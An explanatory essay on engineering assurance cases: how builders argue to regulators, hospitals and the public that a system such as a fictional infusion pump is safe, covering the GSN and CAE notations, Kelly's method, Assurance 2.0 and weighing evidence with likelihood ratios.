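# Assurance cases: how builders justify a complex system to the people who must rely on it

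## What an assurance case is and who needs one

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a defined system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear reactors, railways, offshore oil platforms, military equipment and medical devices, and researchers have adapted the method to artificial intelligence. The property is usually safety, and a case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe is called a safety case. Most of the literature developed around safety cases, but the same method can be used to argue that a system is secure or reliable.

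The builders of a system write its assurance case for someone else. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) include this in their definition, saying that one gives assurance "to another party" by showing that the available evidence warrants a claim about the system. That party usually has a decision to make and cannot inspect the system. For example, a hospital may be choosing an infusion pump, a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The manufacturer says that the pump will not deliver an overdose. The hospital's staff cannot read the pump's software and did not watch the tests, while the manufacturer's engineers know which tests failed the first time and which faults they never examined. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not.

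An outsider's disadvantage depends on their role. A regulator employs engineers who could follow the pump's design, and it can withhold approval until it has the right documents, but it has little time for each product and works mostly from what the manufacturer submits. Understanding a system well enough to assess it can take more work than building it. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) report in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* that assessing the software in the computer-based protection system of Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, probably more than developing it. The delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. The buyer, here the hospital, knows the price, the contents of the brochure and perhaps other hospitals' opinions. The operator, a nurse, knows the pump's controls and the ward but not what the pump does when two of its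 parts fail together. The patient knows less than the nurse and, once in bed, can seldom choose the pump. A bystander, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car, has not agreed to rely on the system and usually receives no documents about it.

Engineers call these people stakeholders, meaning anyone outside the building team who must make decisions about the system or bear its risks. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by engineers and academics in the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives communication with stakeholders as the primary purpose of an assurance case. Its list of stakeholders includes operators, regulators and members of the public.

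Builders are ignorant of some things too. The pump's designers may never have worked a night shift, and the nurse can tell them how people use the machine during one. So builders have to state their assumptions about use in the case, clearly enough that users can point out any that are wrong.

### Trust, and reasons for it

A person who cannot inspect a system can simply trust its builder, as people routinely do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that nearly everyone drinks tap water and eats supermarket food, including those who tell pollsters that they distrust the companies involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever is trusted. But people can easily trust what does not deserve it, or distrust what does. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes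 a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each. Professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than measles.

Raising trust is therefore the wrong aim. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but such figures don't help a patient decide whether to trust a particular doctor. According to O'Neill, evidence of that doctor's honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in the matter at hand would help. She might trust her own doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Such evidence is hard to get in public life because institutions are opaque, the expertise is hard for outsiders to understand, and untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed.

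Disclosing more information does not automatically give people a usable reason to trust. O'Neill argued in 2002 that people place trust well when they can trace a specific piece of information to its source and check it to some extent, and that a flood of unsorted material can leave them worse off. She later gave the example of medical consent forms, which hospitals must hand out but patients often cannot understand. Even if the doctor is entirely trustworthy, the signed form gives the patient no usable reason to think so.

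A manufacturer that sent the hospital four thousand pages of test logs would be in the same position. If it also stated exactly what it claims about the pump and which log supports which part of the claim, the hospital could check the claim itself or pay an expert to do so. This is the main attraction of an assurance case for an outsider.

O'Neill's account also shows a limit of assurance cases. A case about a pump is mostly about the pump rather than the honesty and motivation of its engineers, so the reader still depends on them having reported their tests truthfully. Bishop and Bloomfield partly address this by including the results of quality and safety audits in the case, as grounds for confidence in the underlying evidence, but then somebody must trust the auditors. O'Neill thinks this regress is unavoidable because all guarantees are incomplete, so people must at some point rely on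 trust.

### The parts of a case

Suppose a nurse enters the prescribed hourly dose into the pump, and a motor drives the drug along a tube. A second circuit, the limiter, works independently of the main controller. It measures the volume delivered and cuts power to the motor when the total for the past sixty minutes reaches the prescribed dose. The pump is invented, but the requirement applies to any such machine.

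A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false and that the case is meant to support. In this case, the claim is that the pump never delivers more than the prescribed dose in any sixty-minute period. The wording matters because if the manufacturer had written "in any hour" and meant clock hours, a pump could satisfy the claim while giving one full dose just before two o'clock and another just after.

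Evidence is a test result, analysis, proof, review or operating record offered to support a claim. For the pump, it might be a report of bench tests in which engineers forced the motor to run at full speed and the limiter stopped it in time on every trial. Bishop and Bloomfield list four main sources of evidence: the design itself, the development process, simulated experience such as reliability testing, and past use in the field.

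The argument step connects the two. It is the reasoning meant to show that lower claims or evidence support a higher claim. For the pump, the reasoning is that an overdose needs the motor to keep running, and the limiter stops the motor whatever made it run, so a working limiter prevents an overdose. A reader can accept everything in the test report and still reject this reasoning, because a loose fitting could let the drug run down the tube by gravity and give the patient an overdose with the motor switched off.

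A full case links many steps, so that a claim supported by one step helps to support another claim higher up. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, distinguishes deductive steps from inductive ones. In a deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive step they only make it likely. Most cases are inductive in practice, because testers cannot try everything and engineers cannot foresee every circumstance.

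Two further elements, context and assumptions, define where the reasoning applies. Context is the information needed to interpret a claim or a step, such as the pump's model number and software version, or the wards and drugs for which the maker intends it. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it, often about the system's surroundings or users. Two assumptions in the pump's case are that the nurse types in the dose the doctor prescribed and that the bag contains the concentration printed on its label. If either is false, the patient can come to harm even when the limiter works perfectly.

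The line between context and assumption can be unclear. Rushby describes a dispute, set out by the researcher Patrick Graydon, over what a context entry commits its author to. If a manufacturer lists software version 3.2 as context, it may only mean that it tested that version, but a hospital may read the entry as a promise that the pumps on its wards run that version.

Engineers often draw all this as a diagram, and two notations are in wide use. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the first, GSN. Claims, called "goals", go in rectangles; argument steps, called "strategies", go in parallelograms; and references to evidence, called "solutions", go in circles. Assumptions go in ovals marked with an A, and the standard describes each one as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Solid arrows lead from a claim down to whatever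 supports it, hollow arrows lead to context and assumptions, and a small hollow diamond marks a claim the author has left undeveloped. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

The second notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence or CAE, comes from Adelard, the London firm where Bishop and Bloomfield worked. The pump fragment fits it directly, as three nodes:

- Claim: the pump never delivers more than the prescribed dose in any period of sixty minutes.
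- Argument: an overdose needs the motor to keep running, and the limiter stops the motor whatever the cause.
- Evidence: the report of the bench tests on the limiter.

The arrows in CAE point upwards, from the evidence to the claim. Redrawing the fragment in GSN requires an extra goal as well as different shapes, because the standard does not allow a strategy to rest directly on a solution. The author has to put a lower goal in between, such as "the limiter stops the motor in time under every fault tested", and attach the test report to that. The extra goal is useful because it makes the author write down what the tests showed, and a reader can then notice that they may not have covered every possible fault.

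Rushby finds the two notations similar and thinks they differ mainly in emphasis, with CAE giving more room to the justification of each step and GSN more to the overall structure. He objects that GSN lets authors omit the strategy connecting a goal to its supporting goals when the connection seems obvious, because different readers may then supply different reasons. Drawing an argument in either notation does not improve it. The working group states in its standard that using GSN does not establish that the author's claims are true, and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate.

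### Where the practice came from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a fire burned in one of the reactors that produced plutonium at Windscale. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces both the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. The inspectorate started work in 1960, according to *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a presentation by its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Rushby dates the first safety cases to the years just after the fire, and the legal duty to produce them to 1965. Under that year's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, sites need a licence, which can carry conditions. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead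 of prescribing methods. Chemical plants came under rules of this kind after accidents at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy, and offshore oil did after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. By 1998 Bishop and Bloomfield also listed military systems and railways, and the US Food and Drug Administration later asked makers of infusion pumps for safety cases.

The early documents were narratives about a design and its rationale. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown, and the engineers preparing the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it. They solved this by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. Such arguments were still hard to find in pages of prose, and researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 complained that they had to annotate and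 cross-reference the text to extract them. During the 1990s the University of York developed GSN and Adelard developed CAE, both drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday argument. The term widened from "safety case" to "assurance case" as people applied the method to other properties; Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra's *The future of goal-based assurance cases* already treats safety as one application among several. By 2018 the nuclear regulator was discussing safety cases for autonomous systems, and in 2021 Burr and Leslie proposed arguing for the fairness and explainability of AI systems in the same way. However, the builders of an AI model are in a weaker position than the pump's engineers, because the model learns its behaviour from data and they may be unable to explain that behaviour.

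### What remains in dispute

People who agree that a builder owes outsiders a justification disagree about the form it should take. Much engineering follows standards that specify what evidence to produce but leave the argument unstated. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets out 71 objectives for the most critical software without explaining why meeting them is enough. Supporters of assurance cases want the explanation written down, especially for new kinds of system, where no standard reflects past experience. They don't agree on a format, and explicit arguments can become bloated. In June 2026 the British nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two of its guides on the subject with a single shorter one. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as returning safety cases to their original purpose, as practical documents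 for operating a plant.

There is just as little agreement about who should check a case. The builder's own engineers know the system best, but they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. Rushby's largest concern about a case written for one system is that perhaps only its developers and one regulator will examine it, whereas a whole industry has scrutinised a published standard. He wants builders to start from templates that many experts have already reviewed. O'Neill asks for independent judgement by people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, and very few hospital patients have both. Burr and Leslie want the people affected by a system to take part in the deliberation. There is also disagreement, partly about commercial incentives, over how much of the builder's private knowledge any of these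 reviewers should be able to demand.

Somebody then has to decide whether the case is good enough. An inductive argument never reaches certainty, and Rushby reports that there is no generally accepted way to measure how close it has come, so acceptance is largely a matter of judgement. One school would continue until the case answers every specific reason for doubt that reviewers can find. Another would ask the manufacturer how probable it is that the pump will exceed the dose, and how confident it is in that figure. A more basic doubt is whether safety cases improve safety at all. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at York, where GSN began, judge the evidence that they do to be poor. Writing a safety case takes money and engineers' time that could have gone into other safety work, and the researchers found little serious research on which use makes a system safer.

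## The view that writing out the argument closes the gap

The engineers who developed GSN and CAE think that builders can close much of the gap between themselves and outsiders by writing down why their evidence supports their claim. Yuan and Kelly call this the argument-based approach, and cite as examples the work of John McDermid and Tim Kelly himself at York, and of Bishop and Bloomfield at Adelard. Its supporters expect it to give outsiders reasoning they can check, and to help builders notice what they have not yet decided as they try to write that reasoning down.

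Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a common failing in the safety cases he had reviewed. They held hundreds of pages of evidence, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. But they included little explanation of how this evidence related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess. An argument with no evidence is no better, since the reader has no grounds for believing it. Weaver, Despotou, McDermid and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Software Evidence*, call argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained".

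Suppose the hospital in the pump example receives a report of five hundred successful bench tests on the limiter. A reader might take the report as proof that the limiter stops a runaway motor, that it doesn't wear out, or that it works under every condition on the ward. The engineers who ran the tests know which of these claims they were testing. If they don't write it down, readers will interpret the report differently, and some will rely on the pump for something nobody tested.

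Kelly connects this failing to real accidents. Before the Piper Alpha explosion and the rail crash at Clapham in London, designers and operators had some knowledge of the hazards and some safety standards, but they had not shown that they had considered safety thoroughly and systematically. He adds that a company can have a document with "Safety Case" on its cover and still have no safety case, if the document lacks a compelling argument.

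### Kelly's method

Kelly set out a method for building the argument in 1998, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still points authors to it. The fullest account is in the GSN standard of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group. It has six steps:

1. State the goal. It should contain one claim, with a subject and something asserted about it.
2. Fix the context of the goal. The author records which system this is, where people will use it, and what any doubtful terms mean.
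3. Choose a strategy, by asking what would convince the reader that the goal is true.
4. Fix the basis of the strategy. If the plan is to deal with "all identified hazards", the author attaches the list of hazards, along with any assumptions and, if a reader might question the approach, the reason for choosing it.
5. Write out the subgoals that the strategy requires, and take each one back to step 1.
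6. Stop when a goal is basic enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

The context in step 2 is necessary because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody could show to be safe without saying how people will use it.

The strategy in step 3 usually divides a large goal into smaller ones, for instance one for each hazard or part of the machine. It can also restate a vague goal more specifically. The working group compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by *y*". The note lets the reader follow the move and check that it is correct.

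Authors often set the top goal too low or skip steps in the argument. "The pump has a limiter" would be a poor top goal, because the reader wants to know whether the patient is safe from an overdose, and the limiter is only the means. The standard illustrates a skipped step with a fictional industrial press. The author goes straight from "the press is acceptably safe" to "a safety cage surrounds the drive belts", and the reader cannot see how the second claim supports the first. The missing goal is that the press will not trap an operator's hands in the drive machinery.

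Often an author works down to the lowest goals and finds that the evidence for one of them doesn't exist or covers only part of it. If the author can't find better evidence, they have to weaken that goal until the evidence supports it, then work back up and check every goal that relied on it. Some of those will need weakening too. This is the most useful part of the method for an outsider, because it can force a builder to withdraw a claim that sounded reasonable.

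A team that already has test reports can start from the evidence instead, asking what each report shows and then what the findings together support. The working group recommends this only to experienced authors and warns them against bending the evidence to fit the goal they hoped to reach.

### Starting with the design

Engineers used to write the safety case after completing the design and analysis. By then, Kelly argues, the author can only defend the existing design. The author may have to rely on an estimate that a failure is improbable, when a feature added earlier could have ruled it out. The designers may also have forgotten why they made some choices that affect safety.

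Kelly's example is a treatment plant that the nuclear company BNFL built at Sellafield. The designers developed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that nobody could make a convincing case. The designers produced a second proposal in the same way, and the safety department found other serious problems. Only the third design, which took the safety case into account from the start, was acceptable. The story is good evidence for involving safety engineers early, but weaker evidence for writing out the argument, since an early search for hazards might have caught the same problems without a written argument.

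In response, British defence standards required the case in stages. One standard for military software requires a preliminary case once the team has reviewed the requirements, an interim case after the first design work, and an operational case just before the system enters service. The preliminary case can contain almost no evidence, because there is nothing yet to test. It sets out the goals, the intended strategy and the kinds of evidence the team expects to produce, so that a regulator can object while the plan is still easy to change. Weaver and colleagues add that the team can then derive its tests from the argument, so it knows what each test is for before running it.

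The case also has to change after the system enters service. In its general guidance, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks builders to keep it up to date until the system is retired, and to use it when deciding whether to deploy, alter or withdraw the system. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, another paper from the York tradition, explains that older cases are hard to update because they often leave their context and assumptions unstated. An engineer who wants to change one component then has to infer which parts of the argument depend on it.

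### The infusion pump in full

The pump can show the whole method at work. The company, the machine and all the figures are fictional.

As before, the top goal is that the pump never exceeds the prescribed dose, say 6 ml, in any sixty minutes. The strategy is to argue that the limiter stops the motor whatever the cause. The only evidence so far is the bench test report.

Step 4 is to state the basis of that strategy. "Whatever the cause" is a broad claim, so the team lists four situations in which the limiter would have to meet it: a stuck sensor, a dose typed in the wrong units, a battery change and a restart. Somebody then has to write a few sentences on what the pump does in each.

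The stuck sensor is easy to address. The limiter measures the drug with a flow sensor, and if the sensor sticks, the limiter will register no flow while the motor runs. The electronics engineers had planned for this, so the limiter also calculates the volume from the turns of the motor and acts on whichever total is higher. They also have a test report, which nobody had connected to the claim about overdoses. The team writes a subgoal and attaches the report.

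An entry in the wrong units is harder to handle. A doctor prescribes 12 mg of a drug that comes at 2 mg per millilitre, which makes 6 ml. The nurse types "12" into a box meant for millilitres. The pump delivers twice the prescribed dose, and the limiter permits it because the limit comes from the same keypad entry. The original case assumed that the nurse types the dose the doctor prescribed. A nurse who reads the draft points out that prescriptions on her ward come in milligrams and that staff convert them in their heads. So the team weakens the goal to say only that the pump never exceeds the dose *entered*, and states in the case that the hospital must check the conversion itself.

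The engineers and the nurse disagree about how long a battery change takes. A capacitor keeps the limiter running for thirty seconds during the change, which the engineers considered generous because they can swap the battery in ten. The nurse says it can take two minutes if the spare is in another room. The limiter loses power after thirty seconds, so a slow battery change restarts it.

The person writing the description gets stuck at the restart. The specification does not state whether the limiter's count of the drug given in the past hour survives a loss of power. The software engineers, who wrote the main controller, assumed it did. The electronics engineers assumed the controller would not run after a power loss until a nurse had checked how much the patient had received. Neither assumption appears in any document, and both are false. The prototype stores the count in ordinary memory,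 which is erased when the power goes out, and the controller resumes by itself.

Suppose a nurse has just connected the pump when a fault in the controller drives the motor at full speed, 1 ml a minute. The limiter stops it after six minutes, with 6 ml delivered. The nurse sees that the pump has stopped, suspects the battery and takes two minutes to change it. The faulty controller starts the motor again, and the limiter, counting from zero, allows another 6 ml. Fourteen minutes after the start, the patient has received 12 ml, twice the hourly limit, and each further restart would allow 6 ml more. The bench tests could not have caught this, because each trial ended when the motor stopped.

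The team first considers locking the pump for an hour after any restart. This would prevent the overdose, but the doctors advising the team reject the idea because a patient who depends on the drug could go without it for an hour. The engineers then give the limiter memory that keeps its contents without power and a clock with its own battery. The limiter records each tenth of a millilitre before it lets the motor deliver it, so a power cut between the two steps can leave the count slightly too high but never too low. If the limiter cannot read the record or the clock after a restart, it counts the full dose as just delivered, keeps the motor off and sounds an alarm.

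The new design needs new evidence. Engineers cut the power at three hundred different points during delivery, for anything from a second to two hours, and weigh the fluid on a balance that does not depend on the pump's own sensor. In no trial does more than 6 ml arrive within sixty minutes. They also corrupt the record on purpose and confirm that the motor stays off. Then they repeat the original bench tests and the sensor tests, since the old reports describe a limiter that no longer exists. The support for the revised goal now looks like this:

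| Subgoal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter stops a motor running at full speed | Bench tests, repeated on the new design |
| The limiter still counts correctly when the flow sensor sticks | Stuck-sensor tests, repeated on the new design |
| The count survives a restart or a slow battery change | Power-cut tests, with the fluid weighed separately |
| The motor stays off if the limiter cannot read its record | Tests with a corrupted record |

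The case keeps one earlier assumption, that the nurse enters the prescribed dose in millilitres, but the hospital now knows it is responsible for ensuring this.

The example is favorable to the method. The team found the fault only because somebody put restarts on the list, and nothing in Kelly's six steps guarantees that someone will. The example can't show whether real teams find real faults this way, which would take evidence from actual projects.

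### What a description makes people decide

Anyone who has to describe how a whole system behaves will notice many questions that people working on separate parts can leave undecided without realising it.

The team must decide where the system ends. If it counts the tube as part of the pump, it has to deal with loose fittings, which the limiter cannot guard against. If another company makes the tube, the team might leave it out, but then it can only make a claim about what the motor delivers, and the hospital will need assurance about the tube from someone else. Teams can also shift the boundary by accident. The working group gives the example of an argument in which "software" near the top means everything on the machine, but further down means only the application program, so nobody supports the claim about the operating system.

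The description also has to cover the conditions of use and the assumptions about everything outside the boundary. Sometimes the team discovers that nobody knows the answer, as with the limiter's memory, or that two groups have conflicting answers, as with the time a battery change takes.

An autonomous ferry is a real example of how many such assumptions there can be. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, wrote out what each component guarantees and what it assumes. The component that plans the ferry's motion guarantees to choose positions that keep the ferry safe. It assumes that somebody has given it a valid route and a safe minimum distance, that it receives data on every obstacle, and that another component will move the ferry where it directs. Each assumption must match a guarantee made elsewhere. Whoever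 deploys the ferry, for instance, is responsible for the valid route. Assessors can then ask whether each component's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions held, and whether each guarantee could hold while the assumption matched to it was false.

McGeorge and Glomsrud adopted this scheme after failing to write one argument for the whole ferry. That argument would have needed too many nodes with too many dependencies between them, and the parties responsible for different parts were not necessarily willing to show each other all their details. This limits how much can be written out in practice, because the people who know whether an assumption is true may have commercial reasons to withhold what they know.

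Writing an assumption down does not guarantee that anyone will question it, either. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes a case for an online system on which university students did programming exercises. The developer, the company operating the service, an instructor and Kuramitsu, as owner, shared the document and revised it forty times, expanding it from 4 elements to 134. One of the top-level assumptions was that a hundred students would submit their work from home, with at most five using the system at once. Then an instructor used it in a classroom, about forty students logged on together, and the server went down. The operator suspected bugs and took three weeks to find that the servers could not cope with the traffic, although everyone sharing the document could have read the false assumption at any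 time. Because it was written down, the group could identify afterwards exactly what had been wrong, but that is a smaller benefit than the pump team got.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil reported that people think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding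 again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Participants overestimated their knowledge more for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Discover's *The Brain Has a Blind Spot for 'Unknown Unknowns'* quotes Rozenblit and Keil as saying that many showed "genuine surprise and new humility". *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people.

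The pump's engineers are experts rather than laypeople, so it matters whether expertise removes the illusion. Fisher and Keil tested this in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016). People with more education accurately judged their understanding of topics that were merely familiar, but overrated their understanding of topics from their college major, apparently because they did not realise how much detail they had forgotten. However, a college major involves less expertise than a career in engineering. Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) notes recent views that professional scientists may not be so different from laypeople in this respect, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that this possibility should be taken seriously, but neither tested engineers at work.

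Two explanations of the illusion seem likely to apply to engineers too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A software engineer who has restarted the pump a hundred times may well feel she knows what a restart does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people count as their own knowledge what they could easily look up. Team members might similarly count what they presume a colleague knows, which is roughly what both groups of pump engineers did.

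Caution is also warranted because engineers have drawings, test logs and each other, and may correct a mistaken belief long before anyone writes a case. More importantly, the experiments measure a fall in confidence, which can happen without anyone finding a gap. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) showed this in three preregistered studies. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. They had not thought about snow, so they cannot have found a gap in their understanding of it. The attempt seems to have made them humbler in general. Humility might make an engineering team more willing to look for faults, but the pump team needed to learn one specific fact about the limiter's memory.

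Another experiment suggests that the kind of writing matters. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) found that people who had to explain in detail how a political policy would work came to see that they understood it less well than they had thought, and their attitudes became more moderate. Listing reasons for preferring the policy had no such effect. If this carries over to engineering, it is a problem for the York and Adelard tradition, because an assurance case can easily be a list of reasons. A manufacturer could argue that its pump is safe because it follows the relevant standards, qualified people designed it and it passed its tests, all without describing what happens at a restart. The pump team found its fault while describing the mechanism, and would probably also have found it by writing the same description for a design review with no argument attached. The argument gave the team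 a reason to write the description, because someone had claimed that the limiter works "whatever the cause" and had to back that up.

### When a reader should be satisfied

Supporters of this view ask for a compelling argument rather than proof, which Weaver and colleagues accept is out of reach for most systems. Kelly asks for an argument that is "clear, comprehensive and defensible". Burr and Leslie quote an earlier edition of the GSN standard, whose definition of an assurance case calls for a "reasoned and compelling argument". The working group's general guidance requires the argument to withstand reasonable criticism. These requirements are much the same. A case is good enough when a competent, sceptical reader can follow it from the top claim down to the evidence and finds it compelling.

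The GSN standard explains how such a reader should proceed. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, which can be the hardest part. Reviewers complain of having to do "industrial archaeology" to find it in the documents. The reviewer then checks the structure for circular reasoning and unsupported claims, and next checks that the author has explained each step well enough for anyone to judge it. After that, the reviewer challenges the argument itself, asking whether the evidence covers the whole claim, whether two apparently separate analyses rest on the same flawed model, and whether the tests used the current version. Finally, the reviewer opens the reports to make sure that they exist and show what the author says they show. The pump's original case would have passed the checks on structure, but a reviewer who thought of restarts would have found that the evidence didn't cover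 the whole claim.

This standard's weakness is that readers differ, as its supporters admit. The working group describes arguments as "often subjective", and notes that authors usually know the system better than reviewers do, so they skip steps they find obvious. Readers can also interpret the same words differently. If a requirement states that a warning light shall flash "momentarily", a British reader expects one brief flash and an American may expect a flash very soon. Attwood and Kelly (2015), in *Controlled Expression for Assurance Case Development*, concede that such problems can persist when the author draws the argument as a diagram, and that they get worse when a supply chain involves several companies.

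Readers also differ in how closely they question claims. In Kuramitsu's project the operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience, raised nine objections to the developer's claims before the service opened. The operator then made his own claims, including that the servers could scale up to meet demand, which he had never tested with real traffic. The instructor and the owner found the case compelling, but they were not competent to judge that claim and accepted it without question because he was the expert. This was the claim that failed in the classroom.

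The working group advises builders to involve everyone with a stake in the decision and to review their own drafts from the approver's point of view, although an author who wants the system approved may find that difficult. Choosing better reviewers would have helped Kuramitsu, but it doesn't help when two competent reviewers read the same case and only one finds it compelling. They can use the diagram to find the exact step on which they disagree, but they can't use Kelly's method to determine who is right.

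## The view that a case is sufficient when its doubts are answered

A competent, sceptical reader can find a case compelling and still be wrong. Whoever writes a case is trying to show that a system is safe, so confirmation bias is a constant risk, and a well-written argument can lead the reader to overlook the same problems the writer did. John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, therefore propose the stricter test of whether any credible doubt remains that would change the decision to use the system. They call their approach Assurance 2.0 and set it out in a manifesto of the same name (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020).

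They take this standard from the philosophy of knowledge, where it is called indefeasibility. A justification is indefeasible when people have examined the possible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change their conclusion. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined each one and consciously decided to accept it. The case falls short if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or known doubts that nobody has dealt with. They also use indefeasibility to decide when the team writing the case and its reviewers can stop.

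The original case for the infusion pump would have failed this test. Many readers would have found it convincing, but one question about restarts would have changed the hospital's decision.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had already reached a similar position in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They start from Francis Bacon's idea that people become entitled to believe a hypothesis by ruling out the reasons it might be false. They developed this into a method called eliminative argumentation, in which a successful test counts for nothing until someone says which doubt it removes. Their argument is made up of doubts to be eliminated, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue positively that the system is safe and use doubts to test that argument.

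### Making each step deductive

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that steps should be deductive rather than inductive wherever possible, because "every inductive step harbors an anonymous doubt". If all the lower claims could be true and the higher claim still false, something is missing, and the case's author should find out what.

Suppose the pump's author argues that the limiter works in every situation because it works when the sensor sticks, during a battery change and after a restart. The step is inductive, since there could be a fourth situation. The author can make it deductive by adding a claim that these three situations are the only ones that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side-claim. If *W* is the side-claim, *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the lower claims and *C* is the higher claim, the step now has the form:

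(*W* and *S*₁ and *S*₂ and *S*₃) implies *C*

The doubt is now in *W*, where a reviewer can see it. Nobody can prove that a list of dangerous situations is complete, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a step means only that the team knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. The usual support for *W* is evidence that competent people searched diligently for hazards using an accepted method. An author who does not yet have this support can insert the claim "something missing here" as a reminder. If a step has to stay inductive, the author must record the gap as a doubt. Even a fully deductive case is not certain, because its premises are only plausible.

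Assurance 2.0 allows five kinds of step. This gives authors fewer choices to make and tells reviewers what to check. All five can appear in the pump's case:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The pump does not overdose patients" becomes "the pump never delivers more than the dose entered in any sixty minutes".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts. "The limiter works in every situation" becomes separate claims about stuck sensors, battery changes and restarts.
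- Substitution supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another. "The pumps on sale count correctly after a restart" rests on "the test pumps count correctly after a restart", with a side-claim that both have the same parts and software.
- Calculation works out one value from others. If the limiter allows at most sixty steps in any sixty minutes, and the motor delivers at most 0.1 ml in each, it delivers at most 6 ml.
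- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to a record of what somebody observed. "No more than 6 ml arrived within sixty minutes in any of three hundred power-cut trials" rests on the test report.

The last of these claims states only what the engineers measured. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to keep it separate from the more useful claim they hope to draw from it. One of their examples starts with a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. The author should instead claim that the system passed N tests in succession with no other failures, and then check that the report supports this.

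Their best-known example comes from the Second World War. American analysts found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of aircraft returning from combat but only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour most. But the analysts had not examined the aircraft that failed to return, so their counts reflected how much damage each part could take without bringing the aircraft down. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were fewest holes.

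### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A test result supports the claim that a pump is safe only to the extent that an unsafe pump would probably have done worse. Suppose safe pumps pass a certain test 95% of the time and unsafe pumps pass it 50% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

A pass is therefore 1.9 times as likely from a safe pump as from an unsafe one. If the engineers devise a more demanding test, which safe pumps still pass 95% of the time but unsafe pumps pass only 5% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Someone who knew only how often safe pumps pass could not distinguish the two tests.

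The ratio determines how far a pass should change someone's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pump is safe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.9 to 1 after the first test and 19 to 1 after the second. As percentages, the results are:

| Belief that the pump is safe before the test | After a pass with ratio 1.9 | After a pass with ratio 19 |
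|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 68% |
| 50% | 66% | 95% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

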